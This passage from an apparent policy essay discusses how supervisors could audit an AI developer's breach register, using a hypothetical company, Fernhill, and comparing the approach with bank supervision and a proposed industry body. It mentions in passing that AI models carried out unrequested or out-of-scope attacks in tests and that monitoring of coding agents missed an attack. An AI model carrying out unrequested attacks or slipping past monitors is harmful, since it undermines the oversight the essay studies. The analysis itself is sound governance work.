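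| Measured value and method | 6% (60 of 1,000 runs), test suite 4; also 6% on suite 3 | Whether a new method lowered the figure |
| Breach began | 9 March, 10:00 | How long the breach lasted |
| Staff detected it | 9 March, 14:00 | How well detection works |
| Notices sent | Chief risk officer, 16 March, 09:00 | Whether each person heard in time |
| Decision | Raise the limit to 8% (version 3) on 17 March | Whether the risk itself fell |
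| Decider | Chief executive | Whether this person had the authority |
| Dissent | Head of safeguards: "We have not explained the failures" | Whether anybody answered the objection |
| Reasons | "We expect no attacks in customer use" | Whether the reasons were specific enough to test |
| Expiry | None | Whether a temporary exception became permanent |
| Later outcome | 17 June: two attacks in customer use | Whether the prediction was right |

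A busy company is most likely to leave the last three fields blank. Fernhill could have the software reject an entry with no expiry date or no date for checking the outcome, unless whoever made the decision explains why. Over several years, the outcomes would also show which executives' predictions deserved trust. If a chief executive had approved twenty exceptions because he expected nothing to go wrong, and something had gone wrong in six, the directors would have good reason to ask for more evidence next time.

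The computers that run the tests should record the times automatically, because people who report late have a reason to write down an earlier time. Staff should also be unable to alter old entries unnoticed. Fernhill's software could give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so that changing one entry would change every later hash. If the supervisor received the latest hash every evening, the company could not rewrite the register afterwards without the supervisor finding out. The hashes would not reveal entries that were false when written or events that were never recorded.

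### Six months of entries

Suppose Fernhill launched one model on 20 March and another on 18 June. Its register for January to June lists eight breaches. The "Reported" column gives the day the chief risk officer learned of each breach, which under Fernhill's rules should be the day staff found it.

| | Measure | Began | Found | Reported | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unmonitored activity | 12 Jan | 12 Jan | 12 Jan | 14 Jan | Fixed |
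| 2 | Overdue fixes | 2 Feb | 2 Feb | 2 Feb | 20 Feb | Fixed |
| 3 | Out-of-scope attacks | 9 Mar | 9 Mar | 16 Mar | 17 Mar | Limit raised |
| 4 | Missed incidents | 11 Mar | 11 Mar | 17 Mar | 10 Apr | Fixed |
| 5 | Overdue fixes | 13 Mar | 13 Mar | 13 Mar | 11 Jun | Three waivers, then fixed |
| 6 | Stopping time | 22 Apr | 22 Apr | 22 Apr | 6 May | Fixed |
| 7 | Unmonitored activity | 1 May | 8 Jun | 8 Jun | 9 Jun | Fixed |
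| 8 | Safeguard failures | 5 Jun | 5 Jun | 12 Jun | 15 Jun | Limit raised |

**Delay before escalation.** Staff reported five of the eight breaches on the day they found them, so the median delay is zero, which would look excellent in a summary. The other three took six or seven days to report. All three delays fell in the two weeks before a launch, when a report was most likely to delay it. Breach 4 was still open when Fernhill launched a model on 20 March, so its monitors were missing too many planted incidents at the time. The register contains no override for that launch, so either somebody forgot to record one or nobody with authority approved it.

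The breaches lasted a total of 211 days, counting each one separately. This total treats breaches 3 and 8 as ending on the day Fernhill raised the limits. If the measured values stayed the same after that, both breaches of the original limits were still continuing on 30 June, and the total is 331 days. Fernhill measures monitoring coverage daily, so staff should have found breach 7 within a day, but they took 38 days. The most likely cause is that a type of job was missing from the company's list of activity, and the supervisor could ask whether others are missing too.

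Two of the eight breaches were closed by raising the limit. That is not alarming by itself, because limits sometimes need revising. But Fernhill's rules forbid applying a looser limit to a model whose results staff already know, and in both cases the company launched the model three days after the change.

Four of the eight breaches began in the two weeks before a launch, although those periods make up only 28 of the 181 days. If breaches were equally likely on any day, four or more would fall in those periods only about 2% of the time. An innocent explanation is that Fernhill tests more before a launch. If 40% of its measurements take place in those periods, the chance rises to about 41%, and the cluster means very little. The supervisor cannot tell whether extra testing explains the cluster unless Fernhill also records the measurements that were within their limits.

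**Repeated waivers.** Fernhill let the repairs in breach 5 stay overdue for 90 days under three 30-day waivers. Its chief executive may renew a waiver only once, so the second renewal, on 12 May, needed a board vote. By then the breach had lasted 60 days, so the board should also have been told about it. The supervisor can check the board's minutes for the vote and the report.

A supervisor might check the breach register against the servers' own logs by picking 20 days at random and recalculating the share of activity that went unmonitored. Suppose this turns up two days above the limit that the register leaves out. With only 20 days sampled, the true share of days with unrecorded breaches could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. But two missing breaches are enough to justify recalculating the whole six months.

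These results give the supervisor about half a dozen specific questions to ask, though no result proves bad faith. The OCC's examiners more or less lacked such questions when they had 330 breaches and no obvious place to begin.

### A register with no breaches

An empty breach register could mean that the company is careful, but it could also mean that the limits are too loose, or that staff do not detect breaches or do not record them.

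How suspicious a supervisor should be of a blank breach register depends on how often a sound company would have a breach. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's limits or records are faulty. Suppose also that the register would stay blank for six months 90% of the time if they were faulty, and 20% of the time if they were sound. After six blank months, the supervisor should raise the 30% to about 66%. If the register would stay blank 80% of the time with sound limits and records, the estimate should rise only to about 33%.

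A supervisor can learn more from the measurements below the limit. If a model's rate of out-of-scope attacks varies between 1% and 4% and sometimes passes the 2% warning level, the measure is responding to something. A rate of 4.9% every month, against a limit of 5%, suggests that staff are adjusting the test or stopping it while the result is below the limit. Drills also help, because the supervisor knows when a staged incident took place and can check whether it appears in the register.

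### What no register would contain

A register based on OpenAI's monitored coding agents would have had no entry for the Hugging Face attack, even if staff had kept the register honestly, because they can only record what they measure.

A limit can also be so loose that nothing breaches it. If OpenAI had set a limit of 50% on unrequested attacks in the British government's simulations, GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% would not have breached it. A supervisor can test for this by applying the company's limits to known incidents of the past few years. If none would have been a breach, the limits are probably too loose.

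Pressure on staff is harder to find. In the JPMorgan case, the Senate investigators reported that managers had pressed traders to change how they calculated losses in order to understate them, by some $660 million over several months. The investigators also had emails in which one of the bank's quantitative engineers explained how to rearrange the modelling to hide the growing risk. A breach register would not have included the pressure or the emails, so supervisors of AI developers would need access to messages about a limit as well as the figures. Financial companies forbid staff to discuss business on personal accounts partly so that supervisors can read what they write.

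A manager can still speak privately to an engineer without leaving a record. Interviews help somewhat, because a supervisor can ask each person separately how they became comfortable with a decision and compare the answers. But supervisors also depend on the company to choose and summarise most of what they read, and no team of examiners is large enough to read everything.

### Honest entries and lawsuits

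A company's lawyers may tell staff to write down as little as possible, because an entry showing that someone dissented the day before a launch would be strong evidence for anyone the model later harmed. Former managers of Silicon Valley Bank already face a lawsuit that relies on repeated breaches and a changed assumption, which are the kinds of facts a good register would record.

A developer's incentive to leave breaches out of its records depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose recording a breach adds $2 million to the developer's expected legal costs and auditors find one missing entry in ten. Leaving the entry out is then cheaper unless the penalty for doing so exceeds $20 million. If auditors find half the missing entries, a penalty above $4 million is enough to make recording the breach cheaper. Smaller penalties can therefore work if auditors regularly compare the records with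 the raw logs.

Other industries have tried to reduce the legal risks of disclosure. American law lets a bank show its supervisor privileged documents, such as its lawyers' advice, without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

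A similar rule for AI developers could keep a register's dissents and internal discussion out of private lawsuits while leaving its measured values, dates and decisions open to the courts. Staff would then have less reason to soften their objections. But a written objection is often the best proof that managers knew of a danger, so some injured people would lose cases that they should win. That harm is worth accepting only if a supervisor reads the dissents and can act on them, because without a supervisor the rule would mainly protect the company.

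### Who can ask for the records now

Authorities in the EU, California and New York can obtain some of this information, or soon will be able to. Their laws mostly let them request documents or receive reports, rather than place someone inside the company to follow events.

| Authority | What it can obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents and other information on request, and access to a model for its own evaluation | The duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so it may see less of internal use |
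| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The company writes the summaries |
| California's attorney general | Evidence in a lawsuit against a developer that breaks the law or its own framework | A lawsuit usually comes after the event |
| New York's Department of Financial Services, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Its AI office is new |

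The Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, including for refusing a request for information. For a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.0025% of that turnover.

California's law does suit a register in one respect, because it requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If Fernhill put its limits and waiver rules into that framework, the state could sue over the three waivers in breach 5. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to publish as few firm rules as possible.

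In New York, the responsible department also supervises banks and insurers, so some of its staff already know how to read a list of breaches. None of these laws requires a developer to keep a register with all the fields that Fernhill's has.

### Embedded evaluators

Companies have voluntarily offered outsiders closer access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI developers and committed Anthropic to accepting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

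In the best-documented arrangement so far, a team of six from Apollo Research visited OpenAI for four months, which amounts to two person-years of work. The four banking authorities in the FSB's 2011 report each devoted at least 50 person-years annually to a single institution. A small expert team can still find a good deal, but it cannot follow a breach that begins after the team leaves.

Evaluators also lack a supervisor's power to act. They can publish criticism, but they cannot order OpenAI to delay a launch, and they depend on the company to invite them back. Anthropic's outside reviewers cannot delay a launch either.

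Embedded evaluators would be most useful if companies let them choose which records to read instead of limiting them to a prepared folder. An evaluator who can pick 20 days of server logs at random can discover unrecorded breaches.

### The case for continuous supervision

Wills would replace these invitations with a legal duty. A developer would have to submit to supervision to carry out certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would start with regular reports and ask for more when something worried them. At first they might pass good safety practices from one developer to another, and they would delay deployments or revoke licences only if serious risks appeared.

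Continuous access suits AI developers because many of their risks arise between launches. Breach 7 at Fernhill began in early May, seven weeks before the next launch. An inspector who came only to approve new models, or only once a year, would have missed most of it. Supervisors who stay with one company also learn how it works, which helps them recognise odd entries. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies.

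A register is harder to manipulate when the supervisor has discretion to ask for any document. If Fernhill knew that its supervisor would always check the same six things, it could arrange its records to pass all six. Wills adds that discretion lets a supervisor reward cooperation, because a company that is open about its problems can expect lighter treatment.

The expense is easier to justify in frontier AI than in most industries. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their fees could pay for the examiners, as industry fees do in much of finance. Wills warns, however, that a supervisor's remit may grow, which would burden companies further and distract officials from the most serious risks.

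### Capture and discretion

Supervisors can come to share the outlook of the companies they supervise. Some hope for a better-paid job there. Others spend so much time with a company's staff that its view of a risk begins to seem like common sense. Discretion makes both problems worse, because an official who is never required to take a particular step can always find a reason to wait.

Experience with banks gives some reason for pessimism about supervision. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, examines the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two other large American banks. He notes that the supervisory shortcomings lasted several years, under leaders appointed by both parties. He concludes that supervision is prone to serious periodic failures even when the officials in charge believe in it. He cautions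 against reading too much into three cases but thinks the causes are general.

One of those causes is that superiors cannot easily tell whether an examiner is doing a good job. A bank's risk is hard to observe, and most banks do not fail in any given year, so a careless examiner and a careful one may have the same record for a long time. Agencies respond by giving examiners standard procedures. Tarullo argues that these procedures can discourage the independent judgement that supervision is meant to provide, and burden banks with pointless demands. The tests applied to Fernhill's register could have the same effects if examiners treated them as a checklist.

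Supervision also depends on governments continuing to pay for it. Tarullo cites a report from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its bank supervision staff by 30%. An AI developer that expected similar cuts might reasonably wait for them.

Tarullo thinks AI may eventually offer the best hope of improving bank supervision. A model could read all of JPMorgan's breach reports from 2012 and compare them with the trades, which no team of examiners had time to do. Choosing a model would be awkward for a supervisor of AI developers, though, because the most capable one might come from the company under examination.

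Bank supervisors also took a long time to get suitable powers. In the nineteenth century the OCC could close a national bank that broke the law but had few milder remedies, and closing a bank often did more harm than the breach. In 1966 Congress gave bank supervisors the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it gave them the power to impose fines. An AI supervisor that could only ban a model would have the same difficulty. For companies to take ordinary breaches seriously, it would need milder powers, such as ordering more tests or restricting a model's access to tools.

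### A supervised industry body

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a different model, a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. By July 2026, Google and the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped to develop a version of it.

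Under this scheme, every frontier developer would have to belong to the body. Its examiners would audit training, testing and post-release monitoring, and models for internal use would need to pass safety evaluations as well. The examiners would be separate from the staff who design the tests. Each developer's safety officers could report directly to the body's board, and they might need a licence from the body before they could sign off evaluations. An officer at Fernhill who objected to the March launch could then take the objection outside the company without leaking it.

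Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress does not let ordinary agencies pay but a private body could afford with money from a charge on computing power. To limit industry capture, he wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, and the government agency to be able to write a rule itself if the body fails to. He also expects developers to want their competitors examined, which is plausible for rules that burden one company more than another but less so for a rule that all of them would like to avoid.

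Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same money and flexibility as the industry body. He prefers the industry body because Congress has repeatedly set up such bodies and has never given a direct regulator all of these features. Another reason is that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, whereas only the industry body's own board could remove its members.

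Worries about arbitrary power also apply to the present arrangements. Thomas reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A supervisor with written powers and an appeals process would also have discretion, but a company could at least learn the reasons for a decision and challenge them.

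Neither a government supervisor nor an industry body would know how much risk to allow. Tarullo observes that Congress has never specified how safe bank supervisors should make banks. Capital rules now largely imply a level of safety, so he thinks supervisors should look for activities that undermine it. AI developers have no equivalent rules. An examiner could establish that Fernhill raised its limit on out-of-scope attacks from 5% to 8% three days before a launch, and that this broke the company's own procedures. But the examiner would need a maximum set by someone other than Fernhill to judge whether 8% was too dangerous for the public.
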